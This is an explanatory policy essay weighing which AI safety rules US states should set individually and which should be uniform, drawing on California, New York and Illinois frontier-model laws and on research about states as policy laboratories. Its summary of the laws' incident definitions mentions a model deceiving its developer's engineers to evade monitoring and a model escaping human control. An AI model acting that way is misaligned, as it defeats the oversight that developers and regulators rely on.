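# Which AI Safety Requirements Should Be Uniform and Which Should Be Left to the States

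## The question and the state of the law

States have written most of the binding US law on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and Congress has debated since 2025 whether to replace it with one national rule. The state rules partly overlap, and how much their differences matter depends largely on the rule.

California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident" for events that developers of the most powerful AI models must report to the state. All three define it, in nearly the same words, to include a model deceiving its developer's engineers to get around their monitoring in a way that markedly raises the risk of a catastrophe. From January 1, 2027, a developer that discovers such deception will have to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to New York's Department of Financial Services and two Illinois offices within 72 hours,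 according to a comparison of the laws by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. All four offices will receive roughly the same short statement.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a Manhattan employer that uses software to rank job applicants to obtain a bias audit every year, as WashU Law's *Labor* page on AI in employment explains. In a bias audit, an independent party tests whether a tool's results differ between groups, such as men and women. An employer across the Hudson River in New Jersey can use the same tool without an audit. New Jersey's general Law Against Discrimination still forbids discriminatory results, and an article on Mondaq describes state guidance from January 2025 that applies the law to automated tools. A New Jersey bill to create standards for bias audits, introduced on January 13, 2026, had not advanced past committee by June, according to LegiList's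 *A 1021* (2026) entry.

The first case may not be waste, since sending one short statement to four offices may cost a large company very little. The second is a poor experiment because compliance with New York City's law has been low, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026). Each requirement therefore has to be judged separately, by whether lawmakers can learn from differences between states' rules or whether those differences only add cost.

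The terms used in this debate often presuppose an answer. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a trade association of technology firms, warns of "increasingly fragmented requirements". Divergence, a more neutral term, means that states have different rules on the same matter, whether the result is good or bad. Divergence becomes fragmentation only when its costs exceed the value of what states learn from it or of the local preferences it serves. Uniformity means that every state has one rule, or rules with the same content.

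### Who has the power to regulate

The United States Constitution gives Congress specific powers and leaves the rest to the states. A state therefore needs no special grant of authority to protect its residents' health and safety. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, the law professor Rubenstein argues that most AI regulation falls well within this general power.

Congress may regulate commerce among the states. That commerce includes an AI model sold over the internet to customers in all fifty states, so Congress could write national rules for it. If a valid federal statute and a state law conflict, the federal statute prevails. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, with a clause that lists what states may no longer do, or by implication, where a court concludes that nobody could obey both laws at once or that the federal scheme leaves no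 room for state additions.

Rubenstein notes that federal law can displace state law but the absence of federal law cannot. Congress also cannot simply order the states to stop legislating. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a Supreme Court holding that Congress may bar state laws in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors there. Even where Congress has not legislated, courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state business or burdens interstate commerce too heavily, though the Supreme Court has narrowed that doctrine in recent years.

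Federal rules differ in how much room they leave the states. A floor sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states set a higher one. A ceiling forbids states from going further. Congress set a strict ceiling for airlines in 1978, when it barred states from regulating rates, routes or services. Some federal laws mix these approaches. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits on vehicle emissions but let California, which had regulated first, apply for a waiver. Some two decades later, it set the rules for nutrition labels and allowed states to enforce them but not to change them.

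Fu and Phillips-Robins draw these cases from a century of new technologies. They find that Congress has rarely preempted an entire policy area and has usually replaced the state rules it removed with a federal rule. They also find that differences among state laws have not normally been enough to prompt preemption unless the industry also formed a truly national market, one where economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. They think the development of large AI models comes close to that description and that many uses of AI, such as evaluating mortgage applications, do not.

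The classic argument for letting states set some of their own rules comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 Supreme Court dissent that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies without risk to the rest of the country. Scholars have since questioned how often states behave like laboratories.

### Four requirements and the statutes behind them

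Three of the four requirements appear together in the state laws on frontier models, which these laws define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, but the heavier ones apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

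Incident reporting requires a developer to notify a state agency soon after something goes badly wrong. The statutes cover the deception in the example above and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. They also cover loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), when either causes death or injury.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it identifies and limits catastrophic risk from its models. California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and the security of unreleased weights. The developer chooses what to commit to on each topic, but is then bound by those commitments and can be fined up to a million dollars for a breach.

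Disclosure rules require a company to tell the public what a new model is for and what its risk assessments found, or to tell users that a chatbot is not human. The frontier laws contain the first kind, as reports that accompany each new model. The second kind has spread much faster. In 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. According to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), fourteen more states enacted such laws in the first half of 2026, and Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governorship in eight of them. California also has AB 2013, on the data that developers use to train generative AI, and SB 942, on identifying AI-generated images, sound and video. AI Law Tracker lists August 2, 2026 as the start date of SB 942.

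Algorithmic discrimination audits test whether an automated system treats or affects protected groups unequally. The main law requiring them is New York City's, and according to MultiState no other jurisdiction has adopted its model. Illinois's HB 3773 requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibits discriminatory use, but does not require an audit. Colorado passed a much broader statute on discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026.

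The dates below for the frontier laws come from two law firms, Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026) and Davis Polk (its summary of New York's law). The start dates of the two hiring laws come from Cunningham and Witt (2026).

| Law | Main duties | Enacted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident reports, framework, reports on new models | September 29, 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
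| New York RAISE Act | As California, with faster incident reports and a registration duty | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | July 7, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 2013 | Disclosure about training data | 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
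| California SB 942 | Disclosure of AI-generated content | 2024 | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of hiring and promotion tools | 2021 | In effect since July 2023 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Notice to workers, ban on discriminatory use | 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 |

The three frontier laws resemble each other because New York's legislature rewrote its act to match California's more closely, and Illinois then borrowed from both. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar earlier efforts, endorsed the Illinois bill and calls the pattern "reverse federalism", in which a few large states write a rule that becomes the national standard in practice. Uniformity therefore does not always require Congress. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills, and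 whether those bills copy the same text will matter more for uniformity than whether they pass.

### How much the states have legislated

MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 634 and 99 in 2024 (*2025 State of State AI Policy*). By March 2026 its tracker, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, listed 1,561 bills in 45 states for the new year. New laws have not kept pace with new bills. Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The full-year figure will be higher, since Illinois enacted its frontier law a week after that count and California's legislature passed a series of AI bills in late summer. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026) reports that Governor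 Newsom had already signed several of them, on chatbots and independent audits.

These totals depend on what one counts as an AI law. Brennen's centre counts 159 for 2025, and MultiState counts 144. More importantly, they are a poor measure of what companies have to do. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 27 contain no mandate (many set up study groups or similar), 22 bind only government bodies, and 67 deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. That leaves 28 laws, about a fifth, with specific mandates on private developers or deployers of AI, and most of those are narrow rules for one profession or use. Only a handful of frontier safety bills are introduced each session. When a trade group cites a thousand bills as evidence of a patchwork, most of them are bills its members will never have to comply with. Binding state safety law for frontier developers consists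 of three very similar statutes, two of which have not yet taken effect.

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI statute. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in mid-2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order like this does not itself displace a state statute. Several bills would. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes one of them, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would preempt state regulation of model development for three years. Members of Congress have put forward more proposals since then, and none has become law.

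### The parts of a requirement

A requirement specifies who is covered, what triggers it, the deadline, the prescribed form, who receives the result, and who enforces it. States can agree on some of these parts and differ on others, and lawmakers can make some uniform without changing the rest. Most arguments for or against preemption, however, are about whether Congress should take over a requirement as a whole or leave it alone.

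Incident reporting shows how uneven the bundle can be. The three frontier laws cover the same developers, list the same triggering events, and require almost the same contents in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short plain statement. The recipients differ because each state requires its own copy. The deadline is either 15 days or 72 hours, and the laws also differ on when it starts to run. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as one chamber sent it to the other, counts from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while in the other two states it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

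People might learn something from the difference in deadlines, such as whether reports made after three days are too thin to be useful, but they would probably learn nothing from the difference in postal addresses.

California's legislature has already done some sorting of this kind. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting duty, but not in place of the safety framework requirement. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of who is covered every year and to align its recommendations with any federal definition, so far as that fits the purposes of the law.

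The parts affect one another, so they can be considered separately only up to a point. A 72-hour deadline is bearable in the present statutes because the triggers are so narrow that a developer may go years without filing a report. If a state kept the deadline but widened the trigger to include, for example, every successful attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules, developers would be filing half-investigated reports every week.

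## Judging what divergent rules would teach

Brandeis's comparison of states to laboratories implies that the country will find out what works if states adopt different rules. Some rules allow a fair comparison between states, but others, including most duties on frontier developers, could differ for decades without anyone learning whether they prevent harm.

### What a comparison between states needs

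To judge whether a state's rule works, we need to estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate has to come from places that did not adopt the rule, which serve as a control group. For example, when one state raises its minimum wage and a neighboring state does not, economists can compare restaurant hiring on either side of the border. The difference is some evidence of the effect of the increase.

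States can learn from each other's rules only under certain conditions. Most of a rule's effect has to stay inside the state that adopted it, because otherwise the rule also affects the neighbouring state used for comparison. Each rule must cover enough firms or people for a real difference to stand out from chance. Somebody has to measure the outcome that the rule is supposed to change, in the same way in both states, and publish the result. Other governments then have to use it. If any of these conditions fails, other states learn little. For example, if a state keeps no records, its neighbours can't tell whether its rule worked.

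Comparing states would reveal little about the effects of rules on frontier models, because a developer trains one model and sells it in every state. If it promises California to test that model for dangerous capabilities, customers in Texas get the tested model too. A comparison of the two states would then show no difference, whether the tests had prevented a disaster or accomplished nothing. Economists call an effect of one state's rule on people or firms elsewhere a spillover. Here the spillover is nearly the whole effect, so no untreated group remains for comparison.

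Comparing developers with one another does not help much either, because only a handful of companies count as large frontier developers and they all do business across the country. Nor does comparing the years before and after a law, because models change so much from year to year that nobody could separate the law's effect from the new model's. The harms are also rare. Suppose that five developers each had a one-in-ten chance of a serious incident in any year, and that a good rule halved it. Over ten years, there would be five incidents on average without the rule and two or three with it, and luck alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

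Differences between rules about how people use AI are more likely to be informative. A hiring rule covers thousands of employers and mostly affects people who apply for jobs where it is in force. New Jersey employers are a reasonable comparison group for New York City's audit law, although national companies that use one tool everywhere make the comparison less clean. Low compliance has spoiled that comparison so far, but this is more a problem with the law's enforcement than with comparing hiring rules.

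### Outcomes, administration and drafting

Besides a rule's outcomes, lawmakers can learn whether an agency is able to run it, including whether the reports arrive, whether staff can understand them, what compliance costs, and whether the definitions fit real cases. Learning this doesn't require a comparison group without the rule. One state that runs the rule and keeps good records can provide much of the information, and a second state with a slightly different version can add to it.

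Officials can learn a fair amount from differences between states' frontier AI laws. Once New York's shorter deadline takes effect, the same developer may report the same incident there first and to California days later. Officials could compare the two reports to see what the extra time added. Few policy studies get such a clean comparison, since the company and the event are identical. Officials would lose that comparison if developers sent the early report to both states.

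Legislatures also learn about drafting and politics from other states' laws, even laws that are never enforced. They learn which wording leaves a loophole, which provisions draw a lawsuit, and which companies will accept a bill and what they want in return. When Colorado narrowed its discrimination statute, other legislatures learned how broad a law one state could sustain, but little or nothing about whether the broader version would have reduced discrimination.

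These kinds of knowledge take different amounts of time to gain. States can learn from a failed bill within months, and an agency probably learns most of what it can from a reporting form in the first few years. Evidence about outcomes can take a decade and may never come. The case for letting states differ on a frontier rule therefore has to rest mainly on what they can learn about administration and drafting, and it gets weaker as the agencies gain experience.

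### Why a state may prefer to wait

Even where a comparison could work, some state has to go first and pay for it. Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013) models the decision to go first mathematically, and its main idea requires only simple arithmetic.

A state can try a new policy at cost *k*. The trial is worth 1 to the state if it succeeds, which happens with probability *p*, and nothing if it fails. If *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3, a state acting alone expects a net gain of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it runs the trial.

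If an identical neighbour is already running a trial and each state can copy the other's success for free, then half the time the first state will get the full benefit without running its own trial. Its own trial makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Since 0.25 is less than the trial's cost of 0.3, the state waits. Economists call it free riding when a state lets another pay for a policy trial and then copies the result.

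Waiting leaves the two states worse off as a pair. If the first trial fails and the second succeeds, both states use the successful policy, so the second trial is worth 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the pair and costs 0.3.

| Identical states, *p* = 0.5, *k* = 0.3 | First state expects | Second state expects | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first tries | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
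| Both try | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

The second state gets 0.5 by waiting and 0.45 by joining in, so it waits, and the pair ends up with 0.7 instead of 0.9. In general, a lone state runs a trial if *p* exceeds *k*, and a state whose identical neighbour is already running one joins in only if *p*(1 − *p*) exceeds *k*. The second trial benefits the pair as a whole whenever 2*p*(1 − *p*) exceeds *k*. The country therefore loses useful trials when the cost *k* falls between *p*(1 − *p*) and 2*p*(1 − *p*).

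States also want different things. In Callander and Harstad's model, each state has an ideal version of the policy, such as a health reform that relies on markets to a particular degree, and a version that suits the state badly is worth less to it. Suppose a misfit of 0.2 reduces the value of the neighbour's successful policy to 0.8 for the first state. If the state waits, it expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it tries, it expects 0.5 from its own success and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 from copying when only the neighbour succeeds, less the cost of 0.3, which also makes 0.4. The state is therefore indifferent between trying and waiting, and at any larger misfit it runs its own trial.

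Misfit thus protects a state against free riders, and states can create it deliberately. When two states are alike enough to be tempted to wait for each other, each chooses a version its neighbour would dislike, even if that means moving away from its own ideal. It moves just far enough that the neighbour runs a trial too instead of copying. Both would do better if they agreed to run trials at their ideal points or closer together, but neither can hold the other to such an agreement. Very similar states would have to distort their policies so much that only one of them runs a trial. With the numbers above, two states with a misfit of 0.2 expect a total of 0.8, against 0.7 for two identical states.

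Under the model, state rules may differ because states are searching widely or because each has chosen something of little use to the others, so variety is not a reliable sign of healthy experiment. It would be hard to show that any legislature deliberately chooses rules of little use to other states.

Callander and Harstad then add a central government, which waits until the trials are over and imposes one policy on both states. It picks the one that succeeded. If both succeeded or both failed, it picks the version closer to the national median voter. Harmonizing is wasteful at that point, because a state with a working policy may have to give it up for the other state's. But the states anticipate this when they decide whether to run a trial. A state that doesn't run one may have to adopt its neighbour's version, even a failed one, while a state that succeeds alone has its version imposed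 on both. Waiting therefore becomes riskier, and a moderate version has a better chance of winning. Callander and Harstad call the result a policy tournament.

The tournament helps less often than this description might suggest. At *p* = 0.5, the misfit must reach 0.2 before both states will try, with or without harmonization, so the central government adds only the drawbacks of uniformity. Harmonizing can help when trials usually fail, because a state's success then saves it from having to adopt a neighbour's failed policy. In the paper's example, with *p* at one third and *k* at one quarter, harmonizing lowers the misfit at which both states try from 0.25 to about 0.17. The threat of having to adopt the other's version gives states with identical tastes no added reason to try, because that version would suit them as well as their own.

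Callander and Harstad also prove that leaving states alone is always better when there are at least 1/*p* of them, where *p* is the chance that a trial succeeds. With three states, harmonization can be better only if that chance is less than one in three. With fifty states, it must be less than one in fifty. These results assume that a common policy has no value in itself. If it does, for instance because companies save money by following one rule, a large enough saving makes harmonization the better choice.

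Paying the state that goes first works better than threatening the state that lags behind. In the example with identical states, a payment of 0.1 from the copier to the state it copies is enough to make both try. A federal grant to states that run and evaluate a trial would apply the same principle.

The model is deliberately simple. Every trial either succeeds or fails, and everyone can see which. A policy that works in one state works in the other, apart from differences in taste. Trials are independent, states must choose from the versions already tried, and their leaders care about residents' welfare, not re-election. The central government can impose uniformity but cannot run trials. States affect each other only through what they learn from each other's trials.

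Frontier rules break the last of these assumptions and the one about visible success. If California's rule makes a model safer, Texans benefit immediately, so Texas has a reason to do nothing, regardless of the evidence. New York borrowed California's text within three months of that law taking effect, before anyone could have seen it succeed.

Publishing results helps other states learn, but it also makes it easier for them to free ride. In Callander and Harstad's model, both states can be better off when a success is somewhat harder to copy. The sensible response for a legislator is probably to pay for trials and publish the results anyway, since other states can't learn from hidden results.

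Callander's favourite real example is health insurance. Massachusetts enacted a reform under Governor Mitt Romney, and President Obama and the Democrats in Congress later built its main elements into the Affordable Care Act, as Andrews (2015) reports for Stanford's business school. Under the theory, states would agree in advance to accept the winning policy, but the other states had never done so, and many resisted.

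### Whether states behave like laboratories

The free-riding argument is older than this model. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, applied it to politicians who want to keep their jobs and are wary of failure. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, went further and questioned Brandeis's assumption that a central government can try only one policy at a time. Central governments run local trials constantly. They cite a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 pilot schemes in Britain in five years, including payments to teenagers for staying in school and advisers to help single parents find jobs. In their model, central governments usually run at least as many local trials as independent local governments would, and often more than is good for the country.

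One reply is that free riding can lead states to try different policies instead of waiting for each other's results. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, observes that when there are many possible policies, a state learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's trial. That variety helps when the options differ in kind, but the argument gives little support to small variations on one reporting form.

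The other reply is that states do legislate a great deal, whatever the theory predicts. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, accept the obstacles but attribute this activity to national networks of interest groups, activists and funders outside state government, which they consider the real laboratories. In their account, these networks do most of the work of getting a new policy enacted and create the incentives for elected officials to support it.

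Their account fits AI legislation well; OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill is a small example. The account also weakens the case that states' divergent rules would produce knowledge. A network that wants a rule everywhere will offer similar text to every friendly legislature, which leaves less variation to study, and it has little reason to fund research that might show the rule failing. But networks also cover much of the cost of a trial, so states that would otherwise have waited may go ahead.

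Even a trial that goes forward may produce information that helps people gain political advantage rather than make better policy. Livermore (2017), in *The Perils of Experimentation*, separates deliberative information, which bears on whether a policy serves the public, from political information, which concerns ideology and electoral advantage. His example is a town that bans plastic bags. Other towns can find out whether less rubbish reaches the landfill, or whether shops switch to thicker bags that people throw away too. They can also find out which party supports bans and whether council members lose their seats over them, while bag manufacturers learn which advertisements work.

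Free riding makes states produce too little useful information, because most of the benefit goes to others. Livermore adds that they may also produce too much harmful information, because the state that runs the trial does not bear the damage when an interest group uses the lesson elsewhere. He still sees a role for states on water pollution, where he prefers a federal baseline, which limits the damage, combined with federal incentives for states to innovate above it. Political information can also be useful, since a legislator who wants a good law needs to know what can pass. Livermore sees some potential for this benefit in climate policy.

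A more basic problem, according to Hannah Wiseman's *Regulatory Islands* (2014), is that state officials often do not know what rules other states have enacted, let alone how those rules worked. The problem is worst in technical fields without uniform codes, such as hydraulic fracturing and health care. Companies still pay the cost of complying with different rules, but other states do not get the knowledge that might justify it. Wiseman wants the federal government to fund and partly manage the collection of this information, even in fields it does not regulate.

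METR, MultiState and others publish comparisons of the states' AI statutes, so a legislative aide can find out in an afternoon what California requires. There are hardly any results to share yet, because only California's frontier law is in force, and nobody has the job of compiling the three states' experience as it accumulates.

Wiseman and Owen later argued, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (2018), that much of the country's most rigorous policy experimentation has been federal. States differ in many ways besides the rule under study, they often lack money to collect data, and a single result needs to be repeated before anyone should rely on it. Their main example is soil conservation after the dust storms of the 1930s. The Department of Agriculture built research stations around the country, varied its methods by region, and worked out how to hold soil in place and how to persuade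 farmers. The resulting programme has produced hundreds of scientific papers.

### What has spread, and why

Researchers have also studied what states copy from one another, as part of research on policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to others. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) offers some of the best evidence that success drives this spread. It examines changes to the Children's Health Insurance Program, a joint federal and state programme, from 1998 to 2001. Each observation is a pair of states in a given year, one of which might imitate the other. Fifty states yield 2,450 pairs a year, since Ohio copying Utah and Utah copying Ohio count separately. Pairing states this way lets a researcher examine which features of a state lead others to copy it.

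Volden found that states with successful policies were more likely to be copied than states with failing ones. Evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for those that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when agencies did. States also copied others that resembled them in politics, population and budget, rather than simply following their neighbours. Conditions favoured this kind of learning because every state was running a version of the same programme and could judge it against a common goal.

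Volden himself later helped show how easily such evidence can mislead. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), he, Ting and Carpenter compared a model in which governments learn from each other with one in which each learns only from its own experience. The two produced such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Gilardi (2010) thinks this judgement may be too pessimistic but agrees that researchers have struggled to distinguish learning from competition and imitation. Three states with similar laws may have learned from one another, or they may have responded independently to the same problem and the same lobbyists.

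The broadest study, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy and year, DellaVigna and Kim estimated what predicted adoption among the states that had not yet adopted it. Their key measure runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether similar states had adopted the policy less or more than chance would predict. If 16 states have a law, the geographic measure is close to 0 when 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest neighbours and almost 1 when 10 of them are.

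Until the 1990s, nearness was the best predictor. Its coefficient was 0.36 in the 1970s and still 0.42 in the 2010s. The coefficient for similarity in presidential voting rose from 0.07 in the 1980s to 0.48 in the 2010s. For states where one party held the governorship and both chambers, the strongest predictor in the 2010s was adoption by other states under the same party's full control, with a coefficient of 0.64. A state has lately had about a 5 percent chance of adopting a given law in a given year. Moving a measure from 0 to 1 would raise that chance to about 9 percent if its coefficient is 0.64 and to about 7 percent if it is 0.42.

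State decisions about joining Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, became more partisan over time. When the programme began in 1966, a state's political leaning did not predict how early it joined. When the Affordable Care Act offered to expand Medicaid, states adopted the expansion along party lines, even though the federal government paid the whole cost for new enrollees until 2016 and 90 percent afterwards. The states that refused had a larger share of residents who stood to benefit.

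DellaVigna and Kim present these as patterns, not proof of cause, and they do not know whether most of the laws worked. Among the policies they could classify as effective or ineffective, using estimates from economics papers, party had become more important for both kinds. This weakens the idea that states adopt what succeeds elsewhere. State laws on COVID-19 split by party, but earlier vaccination laws had not, so the pattern is not universal.

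Party control is likely to affect which AI lessons spread between states. Democrats control all three states with frontier AI laws, so a good result there might persuade few Republican legislatures. Companion chatbot laws have passed in both Democratic and Republican states, so evidence about them should reach more legislatures.

### When Washington made states find out

For a few years in the 1990s, the federal government let states depart from its rules for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the joint federal and state cash welfare programme, only if the changes were evaluated. Since 1962, section 1115 of the Social Security Act had let the responsible federal secretary excuse a state from federal rules so that it could try something different. President Bush urged states to use the provision in 1992, President Clinton continued the policy, and by August 1996 the government had approved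 such waivers for 43 states.

Gordon, Jacobson and Fraker, in *Approaches to Evaluating Welfare Reform*, reviewed five of the resulting evaluations for the federal health department in autumn 1996. Each state signed terms that defined its new policy, barred it from raising federal costs and required it to hire an outside evaluator. In most cases the evaluator had to assign some families at random to the new rules and others to the old ones. The government also required all evaluations to measure a core set of outcomes, including employment and earnings. The untreated families lived in the same state as the treated ones and often used the same welfare office. A single national AI model makes such an untreated group impossible.

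Minnesota went further and divided families into four groups. One got the whole reform and another got all of it except the changes to a job-training programme. The other two stayed on the old welfare rules, one with access to the old training programme and one without. Evaluators could estimate the effects of separate parts of the reform by comparing pairs of groups. Lawmakers who want to split a requirement into parts rarely get such direct evidence.

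An earlier experiment shows why the control group matters. Gueron (2015), in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, describes a 1970s programme that gave a year of paid work to people who had trouble finding jobs. Researchers measured employment about two years after people entered the study. Among mothers on welfare, 49.1 percent of those in the programme had worked in the period measured, against 40.6 percent of the control group, so the programme had raised employment by 8.5 percentage points. Among young school dropouts, 62.6 percent had worked in both groups, so the programme had not raised their employment. Without the control groups, the programme would have seemed to suit the dropouts best, because more of them had worked.

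Gueron, who led the research firm that ran many of these studies and does not claim to be neutral, points out that, contrary to a common account, federal officials made random assignment a firm condition of waivers only after 1992. By then the most influential experiments were already under way or complete, and they had depended on persuasion and stubborn state officials. In Florida, newspapers accused the state of treating welfare recipients like guinea pigs, and the legislature nearly banned control groups. Researchers prevailed partly because the state could not afford to serve everyone, which made a lottery look fair.

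People close to the welfare reforms of 1988 and 1996 told Gueron and others that the experiments had unusual influence, though politics and values mattered much more. Both parties were surprised that programmes that pushed people to take a job quickly had larger effects than programmes that began with basic education, and states changed their own programmes in response. This was full learning because researchers measured an outcome and published the result, and governments acted on it.

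Michael Wiseman, in *Welfare reform in the states*, was sceptical of the 1992 waivers. Governors liked comprehensive packages, and if a package of ten changes works, nobody knows which change to copy. The cost rule required a state to cover any amount by which spending on families in the new programme exceeded spending on the control group. This gave states a reason to combine reforms with benefit cuts and to avoid education and training that might take years to pay off. The evaluations were also slow. The national evaluation of the 1988 reform's work programme began in 1991 and was not expected to report the programme's effects before 1994. When Congress replaced the whole system in August 1996, none of the five evaluations that Gordon and colleagues reviewed had produced a final report.

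Section 1115 also allows waivers in Medicaid, but these have produced much less knowledge. MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, describes in *Improving the Quality and Timeliness of Section 1115 Demonstration Evaluations* (2020) how states and federal administrators historically valued the waivers for their flexibility and put limited emphasis on evaluation. States had the same permission to differ in both programmes. The welfare studies got their results because somebody insisted on a control group and paid for the research.

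An AI law could use this method where it covers many firms. A state that introduces a hiring audit could randomly choose which employers start in the first year and which in the third, and compare the two groups' results before the second group starts. It could not do this with frontier developers, because there are too few of them and their models reach everyone.

### Questions to ask of a requirement

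- Does the rule mainly change what happens inside the state, or does it change a product that people use everywhere?
- How many firms or people does it cover, and does the harm occur often enough for anyone to notice a change?
- What result would show that the rule had failed?
- Who measures that result, including in places without the rule, and who pays them to publish it?
- If the rule cannot teach anything about outcomes, what could an agency or a legislature still learn from running it, and how soon?
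- What would a second version in another state reveal that the first does not?
- Would a legislature under the other party's control act on the answer?

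## Counting what divergent rules cost

Differences between state rules can teach lawmakers something and still cost companies more than the lesson is worth. The cost depends partly on how many states have a rule, but more on how the rules differ. One state's rule can add to another's, duplicate it or conflict with it, and rules can keep changing.

### Four ways rules can differ

Rules stack when a company that meets the strictest one meets them all. Of the three frontier laws, only Illinois's requires a yearly independent audit. A developer can write one safety framework that covers all three states' topics and pay for one audit, so complying with all three laws costs roughly as much as complying with Illinois's alone. The reporting deadlines stack too, since a report made within 72 hours also meets a 15-day limit.

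Rules duplicate one another when several states require the same facts on different forms. The plainest AI example is the incident reports that go to four offices. Each copy costs little, but the total grows with the number of states, and the fourth copy adds hardly any safety. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), describes a costlier version in which businesses write a separate privacy policy for each state.

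Two rules conflict when no single product can satisfy both. Suppose one state required hiring software to adjust its scores by sex so that men and women passed at similar rates, and another banned any use of sex in scoring. The vendor would have to build two versions or leave one of the states. Real examples are hard to find. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote that the chaos people feared from conflicting state rules had not arrived. The trade association CCIA, in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), warns that developers may have to choose between states but does not name two statutes that would force that choice. President Trump's executive order implies that laws like Colorado's may require AI to "produce false results", though the Economic Policy Institute notes that the order gives no detail. Even if the order is right, the conflict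 would be between a state law and a federal duty of honesty, not between the laws of two states.

Conflicting state rules cost a company less when it can tell its customers apart by state. ITIF reports that Nest, the smart home company, doesn't offer face recognition to customers in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. A company can switch off a feature in one state fairly cheaply, but it can't train a separate frontier model for each state. Conflicting rules about training would therefore do far more damage than conflicting rules about how people use the finished model.

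When a state keeps changing its rules, companies pay more than once to comply. Colorado's 2024 statute on discrimination by AI systems was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 the legislature failed to agree on amendments and moved the date to June 30, 2026. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a study of the law's economic effects published that same month, still used the old date. In 2026 the legislature replaced the statute. A company that hired staff in 2025 to write the yearly impact assessments may have prepared for duties that lawmakers then removed. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion column in the Colorado Sun, also criticizes the original wording for leaving companies unsure whether the law covered them.

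A single state can make future rules uncertain for developers, and so can Congress. The June 2026 draft would preempt state rules on model development for three years, leaving developers unsure which rules would apply in the fourth.

A reader can usually sort two statutes by imagining one product and asking what its maker would have to do under each.

| Form | Signs in the text | What the company pays |
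|---|---|---|
| Stack | The same duty with a different number, such as a shorter deadline | The strictest state's cost, once |
| Duplicate | The same list of contents, with a separate recipient or form | A further cost for each state |
| Conflict | One statute commands what the other forbids | A second version, or withdrawal from a state |
| Keep changing | Postponed start dates, expiry dates, terms that an agency will define later | New preparation after each change |

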